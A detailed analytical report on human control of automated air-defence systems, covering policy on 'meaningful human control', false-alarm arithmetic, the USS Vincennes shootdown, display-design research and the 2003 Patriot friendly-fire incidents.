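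British policy used to sound firmer than the American rule. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier promise that weapons would always be under human control and that no offensive system would attack without human involvement. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits set in advance, so approval mode, veto mode and advance orders could all qualify. The policy does not specify which of these each context requires.

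NATO's 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and a way for people to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Devitt calls the strategy the strongest international commitment to responsible military AI, but it sets no minimum time for a person to intervene and does not specify whether human control should take the form of approval or veto.

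In 2019, governments in the UN talks held under a treaty on conventional weapons agreed that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". They did not say what a responsible person must know or be able to stop. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Its 2023 mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in late 2026, but any treaty would bind only the governments that ratified it. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, September 2026) still described the rules as "contested and incomplete".

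### Should "meaningful human control" be a legal standard?

Many campaigners and researchers want the law to require "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The phrase became a central theme of the UN talks in 2014, but it has no agreed definition and is not part of international humanitarian law.

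The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to rule out a human role that exists only on paper. Patriot has operated for decades under an American requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, developers and users considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". Liu and Xu cite one definition of meaningful control that requires people to be able to make informed choices in time to influence the system.

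A standard that required real control would also tie blame to the power a person actually had. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zone" for people who carry the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails, even though they could do little to prevent it. The standard would give such an operator a defence and put pressure on whoever designed or approved the system. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven go further, arguing that the process leading to an attack must respond to reasons for and against it, and that a person must be answerable for that process.

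The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance whether a weapon complies. Devitt calls "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous, and lawyers could argue over the word after every incident. A strict reading could also ban useful defences. Liu and Xu would give machines only a supporting role in high-risk uses, including autonomous weapons, and leave the final decision to people. Applied literally, this would rule out veto mode against a saturation attack, where defenders could die if they had to approve each shot.

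Douer and Meyer argue that a legal minimum for the human share could penalise accurate weapons or encourage operators to interfere, because that share usually falls as the machine gets better. But a law that only requires a person to be present may expose that person to blame without giving them any real influence. They warn that simplistic demands to keep a human involved may be "misleading and futile".

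These are good reasons not to put the bare phrase into law, but they are weaker against a standard that comes with specific tests. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Investigators could test "timely" by comparing the override window with how long trained crews take to override. They could also check whether the operator has any information independent of the machine's label, and whether the stop command works.

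Some missile defences would fail a test of whether operators have enough time to act, however well their crews were trained. Lawmakers would then have to decide openly whether to exempt these systems, for which targets and in what airspace, instead of treating them as under human control just because an operator is present.

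## Designing the alarms and displays an operator relies on

An operator can refuse a bad recommendation only if the console gives them a reason to doubt it. Designers decide how much evidence the system needs before it raises an alarm, and what the operator can see when it does.

### Missed threats and false alarms

A system that separates threats from harmless objects can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm. Engineers set a threshold for how much evidence triggers an alarm. Lowering it catches more threats but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

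Suppose a detector has a *d′* of 3, which makes it better than any machine in Douer and Meyer's experiments. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Real threats missed | Harmless objects that cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 25% |
| Middle | 7% | 7% |
| High | 54% | 0.1% |

A higher threshold makes the system less likely to treat a passing pilot as a threat, but more likely to miss a missile attack on the people it protects. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires better evidence.

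Bertuccelli estimated that, for Patriot, a missed missile could kill thousands of people and a mistaken shot fewer than ten. He suggested this difference as one reason crews kept using automatic mode even though the radar sometimes displayed false targets. A low threshold is reasonable on those figures, but the estimate of thousands of deaths assumes a missile aimed at a city or a crowded base. The Tornado was labelled an "anti-radiation missile", which implied a threat only to a radar and the people near it, so a very low threshold is harder to justify for that class.

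### When friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles

Even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. According to the Defense Science Board, nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending in the 2003 war, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Suppose the system detects all nine missiles and misclassifies a fixed proportion of the sorties as missiles. Then:

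**share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × error rate)**

| Sorties misclassified | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |

These error rates are illustrative. Even if the system misclassifies only one friendly flight in 1,000, more than four out of five of its alarms are false.

A crew could not have learned this from experience. If each alarm appeared at only one of the 60 or so batteries, 50 alarms in a 30-day war would average less than one per battery. Most crews would have seen one alarm or none, too few to judge the alarms by.

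The calculation leaves out many factors, including that several batteries could observe the same aircraft, each with its own chance of an error. If all 60 batteries had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. An error rate of one in 10,000 would then have produced about 246 false alarms, and less than 4% of all alarms would have been real. This is an extreme case, because most aircraft flew out of range of most batteries.

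Errors also cluster on particular aircraft. An aircraft with a broken transponder is at risk from every battery it passes, while one with working equipment may be at almost no risk. The formula also leaves out false tracks from radar interference, since they don't correspond to any sortie. An alarm just after another sensor has detected a missile launch is more credible than one when there are no other signs of attack.

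A false alarm does not always lead to a shot. Patriot engaged the nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. That rate leaves out any false alarms the crews recognised in time.

A second, independent sensor can make alarms much more reliable. If it rejects nine out of ten false alarms but also one in twenty real missiles, the share of alarms that are real rises from 18% to 68% at an error rate of one in 1,000. However, it also has a 37% chance of rejecting at least one of the nine missiles.

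The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's displays and software were poorly suited to a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new displays and training. More control helps only if operators read the data correctly, and in the best-documented mistaken engagement they misread it.

### USS Vincennes

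The main source on the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that can track many aircraft at once and guide missiles against them. On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* and another American warship were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. Aegis detected the airliner almost immediately. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the *Vincennes*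 destroyed it, killing all 290 people aboard.

The tapes and the crew's reports describe two different aircraft:

| | Aegis recording | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode 3 only, code 6760 | Mode 2, code 1100, and a different Mode 3 code |
| Type | Aegis could not determine this | F-14 |

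The IFF mistake came first. Any aircraft can use Mode 3, but only military aircraft use Mode 2, and the crew associated Mode 2 code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The sailor responsible for identification sent IFF queries from a separate panel, which accepted replies only from a selected range. Selecting the airliner near Bandar Abbas set the panel to that range, but the setting did not follow the aircraft as it flew away, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought the panel had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

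The sailor announced a possible F-14. Aegis never attached a Mode 2 reply to the airliner's track, and a colleague who queried the aircraft again got only a Mode 3 reply. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial flight. The captain, William Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the crew kept treating the aircraft as an F-14.

In the last minute or so, a petty officer who coordinated track information mistakenly reported that the aircraft was descending, and repeated this more and more loudly as it approached. His own console showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

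Fogarty could not fully explain the error. The petty officer may have called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his screen. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The 7,800-foot reading was real, but Fogarty traced it to 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreckage was falling.

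#### What the displays left out

The senior officers watched four large screens that showed each track's position, course and speed, with room for a short text label. An operator had wrongly labelled the airliner "F-14", and everyone could see the label. The screens could not show altitude, which contradicted the label but appeared only as a number on individual consoles. To recognise a climb, someone had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the current one.

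The air-defence adviser's screen also showed the 20-nautical-mile-wide airway as a single line. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre, although that was well inside the airway.

The crew had a fairly long override window. Evidence of the climb was available for several minutes, and Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. But he was also directing a gun battle. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn to bring the other to bear had thrown books and equipment across the control room. In those conditions, an operator may not be able to use evidence that is on a console.

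In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, offers another explanation for the report that the airliner was descending. The airliner's first track number was 4474, which the system replaced with 4131. The computer then gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its aircraft carrier. According to Cox, when Rogers asked about 4474, he received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner.

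Fogarty's timeline confirms the change of number. It also shows that an operator briefly selected the jet newly assigned 4474, which was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 the crew reported. The released version does not record Rogers's question. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone may still have used the old number. Reusing the number may have added to the confusion, but it is a poor explanation for the petty officer's repeated reports, because the ranges he gave matched the airliner and the other jet was about 110 nautical miles away.

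The crew of USS *Sides*, a frigate without Aegis about 18 nautical miles from the *Vincennes*, watched the same aircraft climb. Two of them took it for a pilgrim flight, and their captain judged it no threat. Cox writes that the captain did not pass this on because he assumed the *Vincennes* had a better picture of the situation.

Recent experience may also have misled the *Vincennes* crew. Of the 150 aircraft that American ships in the area had challenged by radio in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But ships had little reason to challenge an airliner that looked ordinary. The region had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, so there could have been many dangerous encounters even if only a small proportion of those flights looked suspicious.

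The radio warnings addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by its course and speed, so a pilot who heard one might not have known that it was meant for him. Aegis had the airliner's Mode 3 code throughout, and Fogarty recommended that ships also read out an aircraft's code in their warnings, because the pilot would recognise it.

#### What the investigation concluded

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He still judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, and he found no negligence by the crew. He recommended no discipline and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly near a battle. General George Crist, who reviewed the report, censured the air-defence adviser for not checking the altitude, but the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

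The reviewers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have been decisive. Rogers had originally planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until about 10. By then the aircraft was much closer and the crew was reporting a descent, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each influenced his decision.

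The system's design kept altitude off the screens that the captain watched, so saying that it worked as designed is a limited defence. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on those screens and an IFF setting that followed the selected track. Crowe wanted the displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate vital information more clearly from everything else.

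### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers made similar mistakes in simulators with existing displays. They mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and held on to their first assessment despite new evidence. This suggests that the errors aboard the *Vincennes* were not unique to its crew.

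The researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and the officer who directs its weapons. It included:

- an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending;
- a side view of its altitude and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's;
- evidence for and against the current assessment, with missing data and assumptions;
- alerts marked with their age;
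- a timeline of the actions the rules called for and when each would be useful.

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain the choice between a "command" display, which tells the user what to do, and a "status" display, which shows what is happening and why. They mostly chose status displays, because an officer who sees only "engage" has to infer the reasons for it. Officers who tried early versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

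Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the prototype with eight expert teams. Each team completed two simulated scenarios with the new display and two without it, in a varied order. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it. They were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They also exchanged less basic sensor information by voice, presumably because they could already see it.

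The number of aircraft that teams warned or illuminated with radar did not change. The researchers suggest that teams with a better picture may have chosen to avoid provocative actions. That is possible, but they offered this explanation after the fact, and the result would be the same if the display had no effect on those decisions.

The experiment did not measure how often teams attacked harmless aircraft with and without the display, which was the error that mattered most aboard the *Vincennes*. The officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such attacks, but that is an opinion. The researchers also could not separate the effects of individual panels, so the results do not show how much the altitude arrow would help by itself.

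The scoring may also be a weakness. Morrison and colleagues rated defensive actions with a modified team performance index. Johnston, Paris and Smith, describing the programme's final phase in 1999 in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, write that getting raters to agree on a similar index had been a major challenge. They planned to compare eight teams using ordinary displays with eight that had both the new display and extra training. Even a clear success would not have shown whether the display or the training had helped, although five earlier teams had tried the display without the training.

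Later research examined why people stick to a wrong identification. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, found that experienced Navy personnel compared an aircraft with a mental template, such as "airliner" or "fighter". When data did not match the template, they fitted the data into it anyway, and in about 36% of cases they offered an explanation for the mismatch. The researchers saw no sign that they switched templates.

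Six cues mattered most: where the aircraft came from, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to an airway and radar emissions. The *Vincennes* crew believed that the first five pointed towards an attack. They were wrong about the IFF mode and the altitude, and they took too narrow a view of the airway. A correct display of those three cues would have left only the departure airport and the intelligence warning as signs of an attack, and these applied to every flight from Bandar Abbas that weekend.

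Liebhaber and Feher also built an algorithm whose threat ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants. This shows that the algorithm's ratings resembled the experts' ratings, but not that either set was correct, because an algorithm that copies expert judgement may also copy its mistakes.

### Requirements that designers can test

A requirement that a display be "clear" is hard to test. The five requirements below describe something the operator must be able to see or predict, so a team can test them in a simulator with realistic workload and interruptions.

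A display should show the evidence for and against a classification beside the label. Otherwise, crew members repeat a label such as "F-14" as if it were an observation, and check it by asking one another. A Patriot operator who sees only that a track has turned red cannot tell whether it left a safe corridor, jammed the radar or failed to answer IFF. Evaluators can test the display by giving operators wrongly labeled tracks, each with one contradictory piece of data, and measuring how many operators find it before the override window closes. The test should include false tracks, which Bertuccelli says Patriot's console simulators did not train operators to handle.

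Displays should also show the age of each piece of evidence and the level of confidence in it. The Mode 2 reply aboard the *Vincennes* appeared briefly, three or four minutes before the engagement, but it continued to support the F-14 label. A line reading "one Mode 2 reply, three minutes ago, none since" would have looked like much weaker evidence. Without this information, old reports carry the same weight as new ones and a guess looks like a measurement. Testers can freeze the screen and ask operators when the latest evidence arrived and whether later checks agreed with it.

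Confidence is harder to display well. Air-defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that a number made a subjective threat rating look too precise, and they preferred "high", "medium" and "low". Words are easier to read quickly, but designers still have to define them. The label should reflect the chance that this particular track is a threat under current conditions, rather than how rarely the system misclassifies friendly flights. In the 2003 example, a system that misclassified only one friendly flight in 1,000 still produced alarms that were false 82% of the time. Testers can check the labels against recorded tracks. If "high" means at least 90%, at least nine out of ten tracks with that label should be real threats.

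The system should also alert the operator when a sensor or the IFF equipment fails, and mark every track that the failure affects. Otherwise the screen can look the same whether an aircraft did not reply to an IFF query or the system was unable to send one. The Tornado shot down in 2003 probably had an IFF fault that its crew did not know about, and USS *Gettysburg* had IFF faults before it fired on American jets in 2024. A routine check of the *Vincennes*'s IFF antenna, due nine days after the shootdown, found that one of its 16 signal-steering components had no output, but Fogarty concluded that no maintenance problem had contributed to the shootdown.

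A pop-up message may not be enough to announce a failure. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) describes tests in which people monitoring simulated airspace missed as many as 48% of significant changes after interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes. They missed 30% even while watching continuously. Simple pop-up alerts did little to help, so the researchers proposed a history of changes that users could review and sort by importance. A test should therefore disable the IFF equipment while the operator is busy, then measure how long they take to notice and whether they can name the affected tracks.

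Operators also need to see the current mode, including any setting that changes what the mode does. One of the *Vincennes*'s Phalanx guns was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so a display reading only "automatic" would have misled the operator about what the gun would do. The effect of the range setting on the IFF panel was less obvious, and the operator treated replies from the airfield as if they came from the aircraft he had selected. Poor mode displays leave operators surprised when a weapon fires, or waiting for it to act when it will not. Testers can check a display by changing the mode during a shift handover and asking the new operator what will happen to a given track if nobody touches the controls.

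The display should show what a command will trigger before the operator confirms it. In the F-18 shootdown of 2003, a warning that taking the launchers off standby would cause an immediate launch might have given the crew a reason to stop, if it had also shown the track's number and the evidence for it. Patriot's "unknown" button needs a similar warning when pressing it would bring back the hostile label. Testers should ask operators to predict the result of each command before they give it, and treat every wrong prediction as a fault in the display or the training. The preview must also appear quickly and be quick to read, since a confirmation box that takes five seconds to read would use up most of the seven seconds left to the crew in the earlier missile example.

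## How Patriot crews came to accept false classifications in 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, according to the Defense Science Board, but a battery could fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. A friendly jet was therefore in danger mainly when the system mistook it for a missile. The system made this mistake with a British Tornado on 23 March and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Between those two incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

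In his 2007 study, Hawley counted 11 engagements by American batteries. Nine stopped ballistic missiles and two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. The "ballistic missile" label was right in nine of the ten engagements it led to, and the "anti-radiation missile" label was wrong in the only engagement it led to.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how the American military buys software, gives a higher rate of 25%, or three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. That figure includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery did not fire, so Hawley's count is the better measure of mistaken attacks. Neither percentage is a reliable predictor of the rate in another war. If engagements are independent, two mistakes in 11 are compatible with an underlying rate from about 2% to 52%.

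### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. It had just started to descend and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They queried it by IFF, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence said the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the crew had complied with the self-defence rules.

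Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending towards an airfield. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. According to an article on the F-16 incident on the Trench Art website, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the war, an anti-radiation missile usually needs an aircraft to launch it, and Iraqi jets never counterattacked. The crew could not have known in the first days of the invasion that they never would.

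The lack of an IFF reply from the Tornado helped the computer classify the aircraft as a missile, and then seemed to confirm that classification when the crew made their own IFF query. An operator who thought the query was an independent test would have been too confident in the result.

The ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 IFF before the engines started, and it worked. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF query during the mission. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. A crew could follow a procedure for flying home without IFF, but only if they knew about the fault.

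The battery's Mode 4 IFF equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board suspected that the battery had trouble getting the codes because it had no direct voice or data link to battalion headquarters, only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. It counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. However, the codes might not have saved this aircraft, because a power failure on board could have disabled both Mode 1 and Mode 4.

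Early accounts blamed the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated reports that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft and carried a beacon that could not communicate with the air defences. Other news stories reported that the crew had forgotten to switch on their IFF. The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights and that the navigator had not turned off the IFF. Its account is much better supported, since it drew on the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries.

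### The F-16

On 24 March, a day after a Patriot crew mistook a jet for an anti-radiation missile, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to a Central Command statement made the next day and reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. *Machine Failing* dates the incident a day later and says the pilot destroyed the battery, but the report from the time is more reliable on both points.

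According to Government Executive, the crew had left the battery in automatic mode so they could take cover, and its radar misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. Apparently nobody was at the console to veto an attack. Government Executive does not explain why the battery did not fire. Perhaps its automatic setting covered only missiles and the radar had identified the F-16 as a hostile aircraft.

It is also uncertain what the pilot knew. The Air Force insisted that he did not realise the radar was American, and the Defense Science Board describes an attack on what the pilot believed was an enemy missile site. But Trench Art quotes Lambeth's finding that many allied aircrew considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. Some had to release chaff, manoeuvre hard and call a radar aircraft to get a battery to break its lock. One F-16 pilot said the strike had left one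 fewer radar to target them. That remark shows how pilots felt about Patriot, but it is not evidence that the pilot who fired knew the radar was American.

### The standby order and the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby, apparently to get a "second look" at each target before firing (Hawley 2017). Patriot could still select targets in automatic mode, but it could not fire until at least one launcher returned to ready.

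The safeguard added a form of human approval to veto mode, since nothing would fire until somebody acted. Ordinary approval applies to a particular track, but the order that released this missile was about launchers. It named no target and sounded like preparation.

The safeguard therefore worked only if whoever ordered the launchers to ready knew that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so that "ready" meant "fire". An officer who knew this would examine the track before readying the launchers, but one who did not know it, or forgot it, would probably ready them first, because that is a natural response to an incoming missile.

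Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to their carrier after a bombing mission over Baghdad. Below them, a Patriot battalion was protecting American troops in the Karbala Gap, a narrow part of the invasion route where intelligence officers expected chemical missile attacks.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the events, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told battalion headquarters, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected the jet and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending.

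The battalion's tactical director, the headquarters officer in charge of engagements, then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember what the order would do. The first available launcher fired automatically, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, found that the air-defence network already had the correct identification, because an American radar aircraft was tracking both jets as friendly. Patriot had separate tracks for the jets, labelled "unknown", and never matched them with the radar aircraft's. The operator had not been monitoring the available information before the misclassification and did not examine the track before giving the order.

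*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, gives a more sympathetic account. His unnamed sources said that an operator could have pressed a key to see whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but that the missiles launched before anyone could check. This is compatible with CNA's finding that nobody looked. The time was short partly because the order itself started the launch. If the director had known that, he could have used the remaining seconds for the check before giving the order.

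According to the Post's article, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. If so, the director meant to fire, and the safeguard worked mechanically because a person approved the shot, though on bad information. Hawley, CNA and Riggs all describe an order to change the launchers' state, followed by an automatic launch. Their version is more likely, and a short public summary could easily have merged the two steps.

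#### Three units that agreed

Central Command found that the matching reports made the two batteries and the headquarters "increasingly confident" that they were detecting the same hostile missile. How much confidence the reports justified depends on whether the units' mistakes were independent. Suppose that each unit mistakes a friendly jet for a missile once in 1,000 cases. All three will make that mistake together only once in a billion cases if their mistakes are independent, but may do so as often as once in 1,000 if a common cause misleads them all.

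The units used the same kind of radar and software, and the headquarters had learned of the track from one of the batteries. The radar aircraft was a more independent source, and it had the jets listed as friendly.

### Where the missile track came from

The published accounts do not agree on what the crews were looking at.

| Account | What appeared as a ballistic missile |
|---|---|
| Hawley, 2007 | The F/A-18, misclassified |
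| Hawley, 2017 | A false track caused by radar interference |
| CNA | The lead F/A-18, misclassified |
| The Washington Post, on Central Command's summary | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile |
| Riggs | The F/A-18, displayed as a missile |
| *Machine Failing* | A false trajectory, produced when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft |

In his later account, Hawley explains how an interceptor fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist could hit a jet. Patriot's newest interceptor switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile and instead found the F/A-18, which was "in the wrong place at the wrong time". This is possible, but a jet would rarely happen to be near the predicted position of a nonexistent missile.

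*Machine Failing* attributes the false trajectory to several radars following one aircraft. If that is correct, it was no coincidence that the aircraft was near the trajectory. Both sides would then be partly right, since the radars detected a real jet but the missile's path was false.

Some details in Riggs's account also suggest that the supposed missile was a real jet with the wrong label. His sources said the headquarters display showed one ballistic missile and one unknown track, which matches two jets, one of them mislabelled. The other jet's symbol later changed from "unknown" to "ballistic missile" as well. This evidence is weak because two jets flying close together can appear as one track, in which case the missile would be an extra object. Riggs and CNA also disagree on whether White was flying the lead jet. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working,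 so investigators could not replay the displays.

Whether crews could have caught the error by rechecking the track depends on how the track arose. If Patriot had put a missile's label on a jet's ordinary track, the recorded speed would have revealed the mistake. If interference had also corrupted the speed, the track might have looked like a real missile's, and only outside information, such as the radar aircraft's identification, would have helped.

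### Why the crews believed the system

Hawley traces the crews' trust to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot first fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in automatic mode. He writes that the Army came out of that war "very full of itself" about Patriot and grew complacent. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses on friendly aircraft, and outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped.

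The same war also showed that the software could fail without the crew knowing. A Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* recounts how a timing error had grown while the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had developed a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. A crew that knew this history would have had good reason to doubt the display, but the Army's culture emphasised Patriot's successes.

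According to Hawley, the Army cut crews' training after 1991 and let their experience level fall. For 12 years, the officers who controlled engagements had practised mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about the dangers of relying on automatic mode, but he says he made no progress with system and training developers.

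The drills also rewarded the wrong behaviour. In a drill where every label is correct, a crew that stops to question one only loses time. Crews can do well in such drills for years and reasonably conclude they are ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the drills as "rote drills", in which crews mastered a procedure instead of practising judgement. In 2007, Hawley quoted a summary of the culture around them: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

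The U.S. Army's internal information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) reported that units concentrated so much on passing their crew qualification that it limited their ability to carry out their missions. They also knew little about the data loaded into Patriot at start-up or how it affected the air battle. If that data included the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, the crew that fired on the Tornado would not have known how broad those criteria were or how weak the resulting classification was as evidence.

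The Army had evidence of misclassification well before the war. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000, and more simulated attacks on friendly forces occurred in an exercise in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. *Machine Failing* quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's account that testing had revealed that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training.

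Hawley found the same pattern in two decades of test reports. Those in charge of Patriot's development assumed that operators would compensate for the known weaknesses in classification, but never tested whether they could. Many of the operators had not been trained to expect the system to confuse an aircraft with a missile, and still believed that it would not.

The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, both in the battery cabins and at battalion headquarters. The standby safeguard depended heavily on the people at headquarters, who had to remember each battery's mode. Hawley does not say how experienced the tactical director was on 2 April, so inexperience is a plausible but unproven explanation for his order.

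The Navy ran Aegis, a similar system, differently from the way the Army ran Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the two and concludes that choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organisation. It adds that mishaps remain possible even where efforts to reduce the bias succeed, especially under stress.

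#### A battalion that already had doubts

The battalion that shot down the F/A-18 did not trust Patriot blindly. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs saw false missile tracks appear repeatedly on the battalion's screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told the news crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports about the false tracks, and the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. When another battery destroyed the first real Iraqi missile of the war, a soldier in its control cabin said he had at first wondered whether it was real.

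These are stronger evidence than Riggs's account of 2 April because he saw most of them himself. They suggest that the battalion knew the system could be wrong but had no reliable way to tell when. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so soldiers had to learn from the ones that happened to appear. According to Riggs's sources, the track on 2 April looked different from all of those because it had a launch point in Iraq, an impact point on the battery and support from other units. The soldiers' experience may have misled them if they assumed that a track unlike the earlier false ones was real.

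Other units had less warning. According to an Army document that Riggs quotes, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army paper confirms that batteries in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia did not share information about such anomalies. The crew that shot down the Tornado belonged to a different brigade from the battalion Riggs accompanied. Their training had not covered how to recognise false alarms, and there is no public evidence that they had heard about the false tracks.

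*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators would probably not have made much difference, because Patriot's identification problems left them with little time or information for overruling the system. The objection is fair for the Tornado, because a sceptical crew would have seen the same symbol and the same lack of an IFF reply, with no data link to check them against. But waiting would probably have changed the label, as the Royal Air Force's board concluded, so the training to engage early may have done more harm than the crew's trust in the system. The objection is weaker for the F/A-18, because useful information was available and nobody looked at it.

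Two other decisions in the same battalion suggest that crews could refuse a false label in better conditions. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's display changed the surviving F/A-18's label to "ballistic missile." Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and held fire to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had fired on White's jet saw 15 ballistic missiles on its display at once. It had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system enough to do so. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft.

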